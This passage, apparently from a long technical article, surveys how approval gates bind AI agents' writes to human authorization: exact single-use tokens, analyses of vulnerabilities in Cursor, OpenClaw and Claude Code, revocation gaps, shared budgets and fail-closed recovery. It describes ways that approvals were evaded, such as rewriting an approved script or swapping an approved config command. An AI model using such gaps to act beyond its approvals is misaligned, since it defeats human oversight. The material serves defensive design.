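Mixing can also happen by accident, because a program that gathers evidence from several services may pick the newest valid item of each kind. One way to prevent this is to write the version number into the grant, so that approval 3 permits closing ticket 42 only at version 7. The approval service must then obtain the version and certify it. Coherent lets the ticket service certify the version instead, while still tying it to a particular approval.

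A version check alone would not be enough, because it would catch an approval for an outdated ticket but not one the owner had withdrawn. Many web services support version checks through the HTTP header If-Match, which tells the server to reject a write if the data has changed since the client read it. If the owner withdrew approval 3 while the ticket was still at version 7, the check would pass and the server would make the change.

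It is unknown how often real systems mix evidence in this way. Santos-Grueiro found it only in cases built to demonstrate it. In one of them, a LangChain gate applied the mixed write after the coherence check was removed. The problem can arise only when a gate combines evidence from more than one approval, so a system that issues a single self-contained token for each write avoids it.

### Seventeen flaws in agent products

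Simpler mistakes have occurred in real products. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published security advisories about Cursor, OpenClaw and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Santos-Grueiro set the selection rules before reading the advisories. Each official record had to name a patched version, an approval or policy, and a lasting effect beyond what that approval or policy allowed. The rules excluded errors in interpreting commands, forged approvals, approvals that an agent gave itself, and actions that ran without any approval. Santos-Grueiro also left out four advisories whose meaning was open to dispute.

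In 12 of the 17 cases, the approval never covered what the product executed, even if nothing changed between approval and execution. These include two OpenClaw flaws, one that mixed up nodes and one that mishandled spaces. In another case, Cursor's installation window hid some of a command's arguments, so the user approved less than Cursor would run.

In the other five, the approval stayed valid after the facts had changed. GitLab Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's system.run approvals did not bind mutable script operands* (2026) describes how someone could get approval to run a script, rewrite the script and then run the new version. The command did not change, so a hash of it would still have matched. OpenClaw's developers released a first fix on 7 March 2026, but a review the next day found that it did not protect scripts run with Bun or Deno, two programs for running JavaScript. The complete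 fix, released on 9 March, compares these scripts with a snapshot taken at approval.

Cursor had a similar problem with a settings file that contains commands for starting external tools. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), an attacker who could edit the file in a shared repository could wait until a colleague had approved a harmless entry and then replace its command. Cursor would run the new command without asking again. Its developers fixed this in version 1.3.

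Fourteen of the 17 fixes check the grant's scope or validity, or a detail of the request. CTA requires all of these checks for every write. The other three fixes check an outside fact, such as the contents of a script. CTA helps with those only if the policy's author listed the fact as a premise, and the incomplete fix for OpenClaw's scripts shows how easily developers can miss such a fact.

Vendors classified four of the five outdated approvals as *time-of-check to time-of-use* flaws, in which something changes between the check and the action. They gave none of the other 12 flaws that label. A developer who looked only for changes after approval would have missed most of the flaws in the collection.

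The numbers do not measure how common these flaws are. Thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw, so the 12-to-5 split may reflect that product, and how closely people examined it, more than agents in general. Santos-Grueiro decided which part of CTA each flaw violated. An AI agent separately applied the selection rules and agreed on 18 of the 21 advisories considered. The advisories record exploitable weaknesses, and most do not establish that anyone exploited them.

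### Broad credentials and single-use tokens

A *bearer credential*, such as a password or the API token in the PocketOS case, works for whoever holds it until it expires or someone cancels it. It is convenient because an agent can use it for hours without asking permission again.

An exact token is of little use to a thief because it works for only one write, at one sink, for a short time. Designs differ in what the token contains, but each item limits a particular kind of misuse. A hash of the request prevents changes to it, and the sink's name prevents the token's use at another sink. An expiry time limits how long an outdated approval stays valid, and a nonce prevents reuse. *Insuring Every Action* (2026), a proposal for pricing the risk of each agent action, adds the policy version and a hash of the facts the decision relied on.

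To enforce single use, the gate has to keep a record of the nonces it has already accepted. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) tested a small gate of this kind by presenting a token again immediately after its first use. The gate rejected all 452 attempts. The test ran within a single process, so it does not show whether the gate would still reject a used token after a restart, which would erase a list kept only in memory.

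Rejecting used tokens does not stop an agent from repeating an action with a new token. Suppose an agent sends a $500 payment and the bank makes the transfer, but the bank's reply gets lost. The agent assumes the payment failed, asks for a new token and pays again, having used each token only once. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) addresses this by giving the action an identity that stays the same whichever token the agent presents. The user's confirmation applies to that action and sets a budget for it. If the budget is one payment, a new token does not let the agent pay again.

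Proposals for exact tokens have also reached the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. *Execution Finality for Agentic AI* (Das, 2026) proposes an "execution handle" that expires, works once and is valid only at a named sink. The handle contains a hash of the operation, and the sink must independently determine what operation it is about to perform and check it against that hash, so holding the handle is not enough to authorize any other operation.

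Das's document is an individual Internet-Draft, not a standard. Anyone can submit such a draft, it lapses after six months unless the author renews it, and the IETF says to cite it only as "work in progress". Das is the sole author and has filed patent applications on the design. Microsoft has adopted a similar idea for its Agent Governance Toolkit. According to Santos-Grueiro, a design decision that Microsoft accepted in September 2026 calls for one-time approvals tied to a specific action. That decision applies only to Microsoft's own software and is not an industry standard either.

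### When the final request is not yet known

An exact token requires an exact request, which an agent often does not have when it starts work. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug and publish the result. The developer is available to give approval at the start, but nobody can hash code that the agent has not written. The agent has to finish the work, ask for approval and wait. If it then corrects a typo, the approval no longer applies.

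The facts behind a request can change as well. In *Insuring Every Action*, an agent cannot use its token for the original action if those facts have changed since the decision. The system must then request a new decision, fall back on a safer action or refer the matter to someone else.

Santos-Grueiro measured some of these drawbacks. One policy tied each approval to the version of a whole ticket, so a change to any field cancelled it. The gate refused three or four writes from each of the five models tested because of a change to a field that the agent had not read. The models also sometimes sent two approved changes to the same ticket together, and the first invalidated the approval for the second by creating a new version of the ticket. In a separate test, 16 programs tried to update the same record at once with approvals for the same version. Only one in 16 writes succeeded, and making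 the approvals last longer than a short minimum did not raise that rate.

Narrower premises avoid some of these refusals. If closing a ticket depends only on its status and the customer's latest message, the approval need not expire when someone corrects a spelling mistake in the title. In another of Santos-Grueiro's tests, an unrelated change elsewhere in the service caused the gate to refuse all nine harmless writes. When the evidence covered only the facts relevant to each write, all nine went through. However, a narrow policy may leave out a fact that turns out to matter.

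Exact approvals also take up people's time. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys how agent products ask for approval and treats measures against approval fatigue as a basic part of the design. A person who has to approve hundreds of small requests may stop reading them, which would make the approvals worthless even if each token were exact. OpenAI's coding agent Codex makes fewer requests by asking only about operations that would reach outside a sandbox. LangChain lets a reviewer edit a request before approving it, which saves a round of rejection and resubmission, but the approval then has to cover the edited version.

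Alternatively, a person can approve a general rule, and the issuer can create an exact token for each request that falls within it. A company might let an agent issue refunds of up to $50 each and $1,000 a day in total. The agent does not need to know the customers or amounts in advance, and nobody has to approve each refund. *AGATE* supports limits on the target, the amount per call, the total amount and the number of uses. Das allows lighter checks for low-risk actions, such as a short-lived stored permission. CTA accepts standing rules too, including an "Allow Always" button, as long as the issuer creates a separate grant for each exact write and the recorded rule covers everything in the request.

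The rule itself can still be too broad. When a user chose to always allow a command, OpenClaw sometimes saved approval for the wrong part of it, according to GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-6j27-pc5c-m8w8*. Some commands are wrappers that only start another program, perhaps with a time limit. OpenClaw saved the approval for the wrapper, so a user who had approved one harmless program could unknowingly have approved any other program started through that wrapper. The corrected version saves approval for the program inside the wrapper and fails closed if it cannot identify that program.

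## How is the check tied to the write itself?

A gate can check a token correctly and still let an unauthorized write through if the owner withdraws approval between the check and the commit. Vendors identified this *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem in four of the approval flaws in the previous section. The gap may last only milliseconds, but it can last hours if the agent waits for a tool, a queue or a person between getting permission and writing.

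Checking again just before the write shortens the gap between check and write but does not close it. Suppose a user has approved merging a pull request, a proposed set of changes to a GitHub repository. The agent confirms that the latest commit in the pull request is still the approved one, then merges, but somebody may have added another commit in between. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Does Authorization End?*, tried this with GitHub's official server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The server read the approved commit, a new commit then replaced it, and the server merged the new one. Checking more often would not have helped, because the commit could change after any check.

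GitHub's own API lets the caller send the approved commit's identifier with the merge request, and GitHub merges only if that commit is still the latest. In 25 paired tests, GitHub merged every unchanged pull request and rejected every changed one. The MCP tool did not offer this option. Santos-Grueiro examined 20 operations for which the provider's own interface had such a safeguard, and checked whether it survived in the tool an agent would use. Eleven tools kept the safeguard, two dropped it, two weakened it, and five moved it to a different point in the process. An agent may therefore be unable to make a safe write even when the service behind the tool supports one.

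GitHub's condition covers the commit but not the approval. If the user withdraws approval while the commit stays the same, the merge still goes ahead. To prevent that, the sink has to check the permission and the data in the same *atomic* step as the write, meaning that no other change can happen between the check and the write. How difficult this is depends on where the permission and the data are stored.

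### One database

The check is easiest to tie to the write when a single database holds both the approvals and the data. A *transaction* groups several operations so that either all of them take effect or none does. The sink starts a transaction, locks the relevant records, checks the approval, makes the change and commits.

If an approval is withdrawn during the transaction, the withdrawal has to wait. Santos-Grueiro tested this with a sink that appends entries to a record. With the lock, a withdrawal that arrived between the check and the append took effect only after the append had finished. Without the lock, the withdrawal took effect first and the append still went ahead. The lock ensures that either the write commits while the approval is in force, or the withdrawal takes effect first and the sink refuses the write.

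Other kinds of storage can do the same if they can check several things in one step. In a test with coding agents, Santos-Grueiro stored each approval as a reference in a Git repository, next to the branches the agents wanted to publish. Git can check and update several references in one transaction. When Git checked only that the branch had not changed, three of the models published all 12 of their updates to production after the owner had revoked approval. When Git also checked the approval, it blocked every update whose approval had been revoked and accepted all 12 updates in the runs without a revocation.

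The sink should also recheck all the approvals, not only the one an earlier check selected. Otherwise it may refuse a write that a second manager's approval still permits, which is safe but unnecessary.

### ZeroGate's admission transaction

Wang's ZeroGate, the prototype that uploads test data to Azure, also uses a single database, but only for its permission records. Besides the details of the write, its signed token, which Wang calls an ActionPass, contains hashes of the policy and system state that the issuer relied on. When a request arrives, the gate carries out the following steps in SQLite, a small database engine that keeps its data in a local file:

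1. **Lock.** The gate starts a transaction that immediately takes the database's write lock, so no other process can change the records until it finishes.
2. **Read the snapshot.** It reads its stored copy of the policy hash, the state hash and a revocation number. It ignores any values for these that the caller supplies.
3. **Verify the pass.** It checks the signature, the issuer and the time limit, and compares the pass with the snapshot and with the final request. It also checks that the nonce is unused and that any quota has room.
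4. **Consume.** It marks the nonce as used and subtracts the write from the quota.
5. **Store the receipt.** It records the decision together with the pass, the action and the snapshot.
6. **Commit.** It makes all these changes permanent, and only then allows the trusted client to send the request.

The order of these steps matters. An earlier version of the gate read the clock before it acquired the lock. If another process held the lock, the gate could check that a pass was still valid, wait until the pass had expired, and then accept it. Wang found this time-of-check to time-of-use flaw with a test that held the lock until a pass expired. Wang then changed the gate to read the clock after acquiring the lock, and repeated the cloud and fault experiments. In the same test, the corrected gate refuses the pass and leaves the nonce unused.

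Because steps 4 and 5 belong to one transaction, a crash cannot leave a used nonce without a receipt. If the commit fails or its outcome is unknown, the gate refuses the request. The nonce may already be used, so a legitimate write can lose its pass. When Wang had eight processes present the same pass at once, the gate accepted exactly one. Wang ran this test only once, so it shows that the mechanism can work but does not give a failure rate.

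The transaction compares the pass only with the gate's own snapshot, which ZeroGate has no automatic way to keep up to date. If the issuer revokes a permission and nobody updates the gate, the hashes in the pass and the snapshot still match because both are old. In the experiment, the state hash also describes the storage service's configuration, not the data currently in Azure, so a policy that depends on a file's current contents would need a fresh check of that file.

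### Why a receipt does not prove that the write happened

ZeroGate's receipt records that the gate allowed the client to send a request. The upload happens afterwards in Azure, which cannot take part in a transaction in the gate's local database. What a crash leaves behind depends on when it happens:

| Moment of the crash | Gate's records | Data in Azure |
|---|---|---|
| Before the gate commits | No receipt, unused nonce | Not written |
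| After the gate commits, before the upload | Receipt, used nonce | Not written |
| After the upload, before the client gets the reply | Receipt, used nonce | Written |

The gate's records are the same in the last two rows, so someone who has only the receipt cannot tell whether the data was written.

Wang produced the middle case by killing the client process just after the gate committed. The receipt and the used nonce survived, and the gate rejected a second attempt with the same pass. The test program then sent a saved copy of the original request to the upload service under the existing receipt. This worked because the pass was still within its five-minute limit, which the upload service checks again. ZeroGate has no procedure for recovery after that limit, and it does not resend requests by itself.

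For the last row, Wang discarded a successful reply and had the client send the request again. The upload service creates an object only if the name is free; otherwise, it compares the contents. The retry therefore found the existing object and did not create a second one. Without this kind of check, a retry could repeat the write, as in the earlier double-payment example.

Confirming that a write happened requires checking the destination. Wang downloaded all 4,800 objects from the main experiment by a separate route and confirmed that each matched its approved hash. For everyday use, Wang suggests showing operators whether a write is prepared, admitted, awaiting an outcome or verified. With a single label such as "approved", operators could not tell permission to write from a finished write.

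### A separate approval service

Large organizations often keep approvals in one service and the data in another, each with its own database. A lock in one database does not stop changes in the other. The sink can query the approval service to check whether an approval is still valid, but the result may be out of date by the time the sink writes.

Santos-Grueiro compared five arrangements using a ticket service and a separate approval service. The ticket itself never changed, but the approval lapsed before the last check in one case and just after it in another.

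| Protection | Approval lost before the last check | Approval lost after the last check |
|---|---|---|
| None | Writes | Writes |
| Check of the ticket's version | Writes | Writes |
| Client asks both services again | Refuses | Writes |
| Staged write, then both services checked again | Refuses | Writes |
| Reservation | Refuses | Refuses |

Five models each ran every combination three times, and all 15 runs of each combination had the same result. This consistency is unsurprising because each model had finished preparing its request before the approval changed. All five arrangements also allowed the write when the approval stayed valid and when a second approval replaced a lost one.

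A *reservation* is a short-lived, single-use token that lets the sink apply one exact write without asking the approval service again. The approval service first confirms that a complete justification for the write is valid, as defined in the previous section, then signs a reservation that names the exact write, the data version, the policy version, an expiry time and a nonce. The sink checks these details, marks the nonce as used and makes the change, all in one local transaction. The reservation brings the permission into the sink's own database, so the sink can handle the write as it would in the one-database case.

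The drawback is that the approval service cannot revoke a reservation. Suppose the service issues one at noon, the owner withdraws approval ten seconds later, and the sink makes the write ten seconds after that. The sink has followed its rules but made a write the owner no longer wanted. Santos-Grueiro accepts this possibility and limits how long it can last.

Let *τ* be the reservation's lifetime, and suppose that each service's clock is within *ε* of the true time. If the approval service issues the reservation at true time *t*, its clock shows at most *t* + *ε*, so the expiry time it writes down is at most *t* + *ε* + *τ*. The sink accepts the reservation until its own clock passes that expiry time. If the sink's clock is slow by *ε*, this happens *ε* later than it should. The latest possible use is therefore

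*t* + *τ* + 2*ε*

If a reservation lasts 30 seconds and each clock can be off by up to half a second, the sink can use the reservation up to 30 + 2 × 0.5 = 31 seconds after issue. In the worst case, the approval service's clock is half a second fast and the sink's is half a second slow. When the service issues a reservation at noon, its clock shows 12:00:00.5, so it writes an expiry time of 12:00:30.5. The sink's clock does not reach that time until the true time is 12:00:31.

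The 31 seconds run from the moment of issue, so if the owner withdraws approval ten seconds later, the write can still happen during the next 21 seconds. If the owner withdraws it immediately after issue, the write can still happen for almost the full 31 seconds.

In practice, the reservation's lifetime matters much more than clock differences. In Santos-Grueiro's cloud tests, the two machines' clocks differed by less than a millisecond. But the bound depends on the clocks staying accurate. A sink whose clock was an hour slow would accept a 30-second reservation for about an hour. The sink checks the expiry time just before it commits, so the commit may finish slightly after the limit.

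The evidence for the bound is mostly mathematical. A proof checked in Lean establishes it for a model in which the two services have separate clocks. In every test with real services, the revocation came before the approval service issued a reservation. Santos-Grueiro tested a revocation during a reservation's lifetime only in a simulation that counts time in ticks. The service issued a reservation at tick 10 with an expiry at tick 12, and the owner revoked the approval at tick 11. The sink still accepted the reservation at tick 12 and refused it at tick 13.

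Some changes invalidate a reservation before it expires. The sink checks the versions of the data and the policy when it writes, so an edit to the ticket blocks the write. But if somebody cancels the branch of work that produced the request, the reservation remains usable, because the approval service checks for cancellation only when it issues the reservation.

An owner who needs revocation to take effect immediately needs another design. The sink could check for revocation again as part of the write, or the two services could coordinate their commits. CONTINUITY, another 2026 design, takes the first approach. When Santos-Grueiro ran its code, the code refused a permit whose source had been revoked, but it accepted a permit issued for version 7 of a ticket and wrote to version 8. A sink that must check with the approval service on every write also has to refuse writes whenever that service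 is down, whereas a reservation keeps working until it expires.

### Requests already in flight

When an operator revokes a permission, the system usually reports that the revocation is complete, but requests that passed the check earlier may still be on their way to the sink. The operator may take the report to mean that no more writes will arrive under the old permission.

Santos-Grueiro studied this in Kafka, a widely used system that stores streams of messages in logs on servers called *brokers*. A broker checks a list of permissions before letting a program add a message to a log. When an administrator deletes a permission, Kafka can report the deletion as complete before every broker has applied it. In all 10 runs of one test, a broker that had fallen behind accepted a message after Kafka had reported the deletion as complete.

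A write authorized before its permission was deleted can still go through after every broker has applied the deletion. Santos-Grueiro's first model of the system assumed that waiting for every broker to apply the deletion would prevent this. To test the assumption, he paused a write request just after a broker had authorized it, deleted the permission and waited until every broker was up to date. When he let the request continue, the broker appended the message, because the request had already passed the only check.

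This example also shows a limit of formal proofs. The first model correctly showed that no broker would authorize another request, but it ended at the brokers' permission lists and left out the path from authorization to the log. An error-free proof about that model could still have missed the late write.

Santos-Grueiro's solution, *Effect Fence*, tracks requests between the check and the write. When a broker authorizes a request, Effect Fence records the current *epoch*, a number that identifies the version of the permissions. It also gives the request a lease, which lasts until the broker has appended the message. To revoke a permission, Effect Fence closes the epoch so that no new request can get a lease under it, then waits for requests that already hold leases to finish. It reports the revocation as complete only when no old leases remain and every broker has shown, since its last restart,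 that it has applied the deletion.

Effect Fence lets a request that holds a lease continue, so the message still reaches the log, but it arrives before the report. For example, an administrator can restore a backup once the report arrives without worrying that an old write will change the data again. If a request gets stuck, the report is delayed, which is at least a sign that old work may still be running.

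The mechanism must both close the epoch and wait. In eight runs of each variant, closing the epoch without waiting left the old request free to write, and when the system waited once without closing the epoch, new requests could still start under the old permission. Stopping all writes on the broker solved the problem but also blocked unrelated work. Effect Fence blocked only requests under the revoked permission. In 120 trials with a stalled request, it withheld the report for as long as the request held its lease.

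The guarantee covers only one user's ordinary writes to one *topic*, Kafka's name for a stream of messages, on a fixed set of brokers. It does not cover Kafka's own transactions or access through other credentials. The prototype also hooks into Kafka's internal code, and somebody would have to maintain that hook in production.

Other systems have similar gaps. In Kubernetes, which runs software across groups of machines, Santos-Grueiro paused a request to create an object after the permission check and then deleted the permission. A new request failed, but the paused one created its object in all 30 trials. A second check later in the process stopped the paused request in all 30 trials, although a small gap remained between that check and storing the object. In NATS, a messaging system, the counters showed no stored or pending messages after an operator cleared the queue, but a program that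 had already received a message still acted on it in all 30 trials. Santos-Grueiro chose these systems for their variety, so the results do not show how common the problem is.

### Fencing tokens

Engineers had a related problem with locks long before AI agents. Suppose a program takes a 30-second lock on a file and then freezes. The lock expires, and a second program takes the lock and updates the file. When the first program resumes, it may overwrite that update without detecting that its own lock has expired.

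A *fencing token* prevents this. Each time the lock service grants the lock, it issues a higher number. The first program might get 33 and the second 34, and each sends its number with every write. The storage system records the highest number it has received, so once it has accepted a write with 34, it rejects any write with 33.

Effect Fence waits for requests that already hold leases, whereas a fencing token lets the storage system reject a late write immediately. The token works only after the storage has received the higher number, so if the second program has taken the lock but not yet written, the storage will still accept a write with the older token, 33. To use fencing tokens for revocation, a system would have to send the new number to the sink as soon as the owner withdraws permission, without waiting for the next write.

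Fencing tokens are also designed for cases where only one program should be writing at a time. They do not help when several agents all have current permission but share a limit.

### Several agents drawing on one limit

Suppose a team may spend up to 10 credits a day and has already spent 9. One agent asks to transfer 1 credit from Alice's account, and another asks to transfer 1 credit from Bob's. If both checks run before either transfer, each computes a total of 10 and passes. After both transfers, the team has spent 11.

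In *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, Peng (2026) uses this example to show why checking each request separately is not enough. Each approval was correct when the system gave it, and nobody withdrew either one. The two transfers also change different accounts, so a database that looks only for two writes to the same record finds no conflict. The conflict is between one agent's write, which raises the team's total, and the other agent's check, which relied on the old total.

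Peng defines the correct outcome with a rule called *policy-state serializability*. Agents may work at the same time, but the result must be one that could have happened if the requests had run one after another, with the policy checked immediately before each write. Whichever transfer went first, the gate would refuse the second because the team would already have spent 10 credits, so no order produces a total of 11.

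The simplest way to enforce this is to put one lock around everything, but then each team's transfers have to wait for every other team's. Programmers can also write the budget rule into the database transaction that makes the transfer, but they have to change trusted code every time the rule changes.

Peng's system, *MasuGate*, keeps the rules separate from that code and locks only the data that matters for each decision. The data service's operators label the facts that a rule can read and those that each write can change. In the example, the rule reads the team's budget and a transfer changes it, so both have the label for that team's budget. For each request, MasuGate collects the labels, locks them, evaluates the rule, makes the transfer, updates the total and releases the locks. Transfers by the same team therefore run one at a time, while transfers by different teams can run simultaneously.

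In one test, 256 transfers competed for a budget with room for 50. With no coordination, an average of 79 went through. Peng also tested Cedar, an established policy engine, with the calling program supplying the team's spending total, and about 81 went through. Cedar applied the rule correctly to the figure it received, but that figure was often out of date by the time of the write. MasuGate allowed exactly 50 transfers. So did the single lock and the hand-written transaction, so the test does not show that MasuGate is safer than those older methods. Its advantage is combining separate rules with narrower locks.

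Human approval makes the problem harder, because a person may take hours to respond. If MasuGate checks the budget again after the person says yes, other agents may have spent the money in the meantime, and the approval is wasted. It can lock the budget while the person decides, but then the team's other agents have to wait. Or it can set aside the amount of the pending transfer, so that other agents can spend only what remains. If the person says no, the money returns to the budget. (Peng also calls this a reservation, but it holds part of a budget and does not carry permission to another service.)

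Peng tested these options with other agents competing for the same budgets. When the system only checked again at the end, every pending approval lost the budget it depended on. Locking the budget or setting the money aside preserved every approval.

A system can also enforce one limit and miss another. Peng simulated 256 purchasing tasks that shared daily cost limits, team budgets and stock, using scripts rather than a language model. In a version built with Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, each agent stayed within its daily cost limit because the toolkit checked and charged that limit in one step. The team budgets and stock were checked before the database write, and in every run one team and one stock item exceeded their limits. MasuGate covered all three kinds of limit and recorded no violations.

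Like any gate, MasuGate works only if nothing bypasses it, not even administrators' scripts that change the spending total. The team that runs the data service must also label every fact that a rule or a write depends on, because MasuGate cannot lock an unlabeled fact.

Writes to outside services remain a problem because a bank transfer or an email cannot be part of MasuGate's database transaction, just as Azure could not be part of ZeroGate's. Peng suggests setting the money aside, recording the planned action, making the outside request, and then settling the budget once the outcome is known. MasuGate does not yet do this.

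A shared limit must also be counted in one place. When Wang had eight processes each present a different pass against a quota of three, ZeroGate accepted exactly three, because all eight used the same database. If a company copied that database to a second region and ran the two separately, each copy could accept three writes, for a total of six.

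## What should happen to a write when the gate gets no answer?

A gate that gets no answer should refuse the write and report that the check failed, without implying that the policy forbids the write. Suppose an agent tries to close ticket 42 and receives only the word "denied". The policy may forbid closing the ticket, the policy service may be down, or the agent's token may have expired. If the gate released the request and then lost the ticket system's reply, the ticket may already be closed. The agent should respond differently in each case, but it can't tell from "denied" which one occurred.

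### Four outcomes that software confuses

| Outcome | What the gate should return | What it should record | Is a retry safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | "No", with the reason | A decision and the policy version behind it | Yes, but pointless until the request, the policy or the facts change |
| No verdict | "Not checked", with a time to wait | A failed check, but no decision | Yes, after a wait and up to a limit |
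| Token missing or expired | "Permission needed" | A rejected attempt | Yes, with a new token |
| Commit unknown | "Outcome unknown", with an identifier for the attempt | An open attempt that still counts against the approval | Only if the sink recognizes repeats, or once the original write can no longer happen |

In the first three cases the gate has not released the write, so a retry cannot perform it twice. When it is unknown whether the write committed, a retry may send a second payment or email.

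If an agent's call to the gate itself times out, the agent cannot tell whether the gate was still waiting for the policy service or had already released the write. It should treat the outcome of the write as unknown until it reaches the gate again and looks up the attempt.

Fixed error codes help an agent choose the right next step. *OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) specifies a gateway that gives each kind of failure its own code. If the data has changed since the approval, the gateway can refuse with "precondition failed". The agent should check the request again and seek a new approval instead of resubmitting it blindly. If a reference to an earlier check has expired, the code is "preflight not found". An agent that sends too many requests gets the standard web code 429, ideally with the number of seconds to wait.

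### One unknown check blocks the write

A gate may depend on several checks, and one can fail to answer while the others pass. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, proposes a strict rule for this case. Each mandatory check returns 1 if it passes, 0 if it fails and ⊥ if the result is unknown. Let *G* be the set of mandatory checks that apply to the action, and let *δ* be the step that the system's policy has selected. In simplified notation, the action may go ahead when

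Permit ≡ (*δ* = act) ∧ (∀*g* ∈ *G* : *g* = 1)

If nine checks pass and the tenth times out, the gate blocks the action. No other result can make up for the missing one. A check that does not apply counts as passed only if the policy records the reason. Otherwise, a programmer could turn an unanswered check into a pass by labelling it inapplicable.

The usual alternative is a risk score, which multiplies each warning signal *m* by a weight *w* and allows the action if the total stays below a threshold *τ*:

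Σ *wᵢmᵢ* < *τ*

Zabolotnii found this pattern in the introductory example in one vendor's documentation. The example quarantines a message when a weighted sum of three probabilities reaches 0.6. If a message is 85% likely to be asking for someone's password, that probability adds only 0.38 to the sum, so the message gets through if the other two probabilities are low.

Outages are another problem for scores, because the formula needs a number for every signal. If the software enters zero for a check that did not answer, the outage makes the action look safer.

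Zabolotnii compared the two rules on 174 constructed cases in which a coding agent proposed to write a file. With the example weights and threshold, the score let through 56 of the 63 writes it should have blocked and all 24 that needed human review. However, when the score was tuned with knowledge of the results, it matched the strict rule in every case.

To see why, suppose each signal is either 0 or 1, and the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With a threshold of 0.4, only the signal with weight 0.5 can block a write by itself. With a threshold of 0.2, any signal can, so the score behaves exactly like the strict rule. In general, the rules agree when the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight. The experiment therefore shows only that one setting of the score was dangerous. But a tuned score can stop being strict if somebody later adds a signal with a weight below the threshold, whereas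 a new mandatory check always blocks the write when it fails.

The strict rule cannot help if nobody wrote the necessary check. An AI model from a different vendor wrote another 124 cases without seeing the rules. The strict rule and the tuned score each let through 35 of the 79 faulty writes in those cases.

A blocked action does not have to end the task. In Zabolotnii's example, an agent is preparing a medication order from an outdated list of the patient's drugs. The check on the list fails, so the system fetches a new one and tries again. The order then needs approval from a qualified clinician. If nobody qualified can respond by the deadline, the system waits or stops, and never treats silence as approval. Each action also has a limited number of retries, after which the system can only wait, stop or refer the matter to a person.

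### Keeping a temporary failure from becoming a permanent denial

A gate that correctly blocks a write during an outage can cause trouble after it ends if the gate stores the block as a decision. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (Grynets, Pochernina and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of this problem at the software company EPAM Systems. One of the paper's prototypes sorts incoming emails and requests, drafts replies, and carries out actions such as sending a message or updating a ticket. Before each action, an authorization component returns "allow", "block" or "needs approval".

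The component stores its verdicts because the same message can arrive twice, and the same request under the same rules must get the same verdict both times. The designers also wanted the component to block whenever it could not reach its rules or stored records. An early version of the design recorded every verdict, including blocks caused by a failure to evaluate the request.

Suppose the rules are unavailable for 30 seconds when the system tries to answer a customer's email. The component blocks the reply, as it should, and stores the block. A minute later the rules are back and the system tries again, but the component finds the stored block and returns it. The customer never gets a reply, even though no rule forbade one. Failing closed and letting a retry succeed after recovery are separate properties, and this design had only the first.

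The corrected design records the result of every evaluation, but it never records a failure to evaluate as a permanent denial, so a retry after the outage gets a fresh evaluation.

The way the system recognizes repeated actions would have made the original mistake worse. It identifies an action by its type and target. It deliberately ignores the workflow run number, because a message that arrived twice could otherwise start two runs and produce two replies, and the draft's text, so that a reworded draft doesn't count as a second email. But a denial stored under that identifier would also apply to every later run and every new draft, so starting again would not have cleared it.

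A system that retries writes needs both this identifier and the authorization token's hash, because small changes must alter the hash but not the identifier.

When Grynets and colleagues injected faults, the component blocked the action if either the rules or the stored records were unavailable. Three separate layers of the code enforce this, and the last blocks the action on any unhandled error. When the action was retried after recovery, the component evaluated it again. The tests covered one workflow engine with one cache, and the authors say they have not tested whether the guarantees hold with other storage. Their result shows how the mistake can arise and one way to fix it, but not how common it is.

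Operators still need to know when checks fail. The gate can log each failed check without adding it to the table of decisions used for retries. Zhu and colleagues require a log entry whenever the gateway allows a request, denies it or fails to process it.

### When nobody knows whether the write happened

Not knowing whether a write committed is harder to handle than a missing verdict. Wang's crash tests with ZeroGate showed that a used nonce and a receipt do not reveal whether the write happened. If the sink detects repeated requests, as Wang's upload service does, the client can safely resend the original request. Otherwise, the system has to check whether the write happened before trying again.

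Tong, Dai and Guo (2026), in *AID-Guard*, set out a recovery procedure based on the rule that a missing response is not evidence that nothing happened. Their example is an approval to send one reimbursement email. The email service may have sent the message even though its reply got lost, so AID-Guard proceeds as follows:

1. **Keep the approval in use.** The system still counts the lost attempt against the approval, so no other request can use it.
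2. **Look up the original request.** If the service reports that it sent the email, the system records the result and stops.
3. **Rule out a late effect.** Otherwise, the system needs a signed certificate that the request had no effect. It also needs a *delivery fence*, which prevents the original request from taking effect later.
4. **Release or replace.** The system either makes the approval available again or issues exactly one replacement request. It cannot do both.

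The delivery fence is necessary because a lookup shows only what has happened so far. Even if the service finds no email at noon, the original request may still be waiting in a queue and go out at 12:01. A replacement sent at 12:00:30 would then be a duplicate.

The procedure works only if the outside service gives each request a stable identifier and can cancel it permanently. The service's lookup must also distinguish a completed request from a cancelled one, and the service must keep that record for as long as recovery might take. If any of these is missing, AID-Guard leaves the attempt marked as uncertain and permits no automatic retry or replacement. This prevents duplicates, but a legitimate write can remain stuck until somebody investigates.

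Tong and colleagues tested the procedure in the test mode of Stripe, a payment company. In each of 30 recoveries, Stripe cancelled the original payment before receiving any money, rejected a later attempt to confirm it, and completed one replacement. In another 10 trials, the system crashed after Stripe cancelled a payment but before the system recorded the cancellation. After restarting, it blocked any replacement until it had looked up the payment. None of these trials produced a duplicate.

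Tong and colleagues also sent Stripe a confirmation and a cancellation at the same time in 30 trials. The cancellation took effect first every time, so these trials did not test what happens when the payment goes through first. The evidence supports the procedure for services that meet its requirements, but gives little indication of how many do.

According to Anthropic's error reference, the coding agent Claude Code does not resend a request if its connection to the model breaks after the model has completed a tool call, because resending could run the same call twice. Instead, it keeps the finished part of the response, runs any completed calls and continues from their results.

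### Saving the write as a draft

A gate can also hold a write that has not yet been approved. In OpenPort, a write request normally creates a *draft*, a stored description of the change that a person can approve or reject. The agent can later check whether the draft is still waiting, confirmed, cancelled or failed. The gateway carries out a write immediately only if a policy explicitly allows it, preferably for a limited period.

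OpenPort uses drafts in normal operation, but they also suit an outage in which the gateway is running and reviewers cannot respond to approve writes. If an agent wants to issue a refund while the approval system is down, the request can wait in a queue. The agent does not have to keep resubmitting it, and the reviewer later sees the original.

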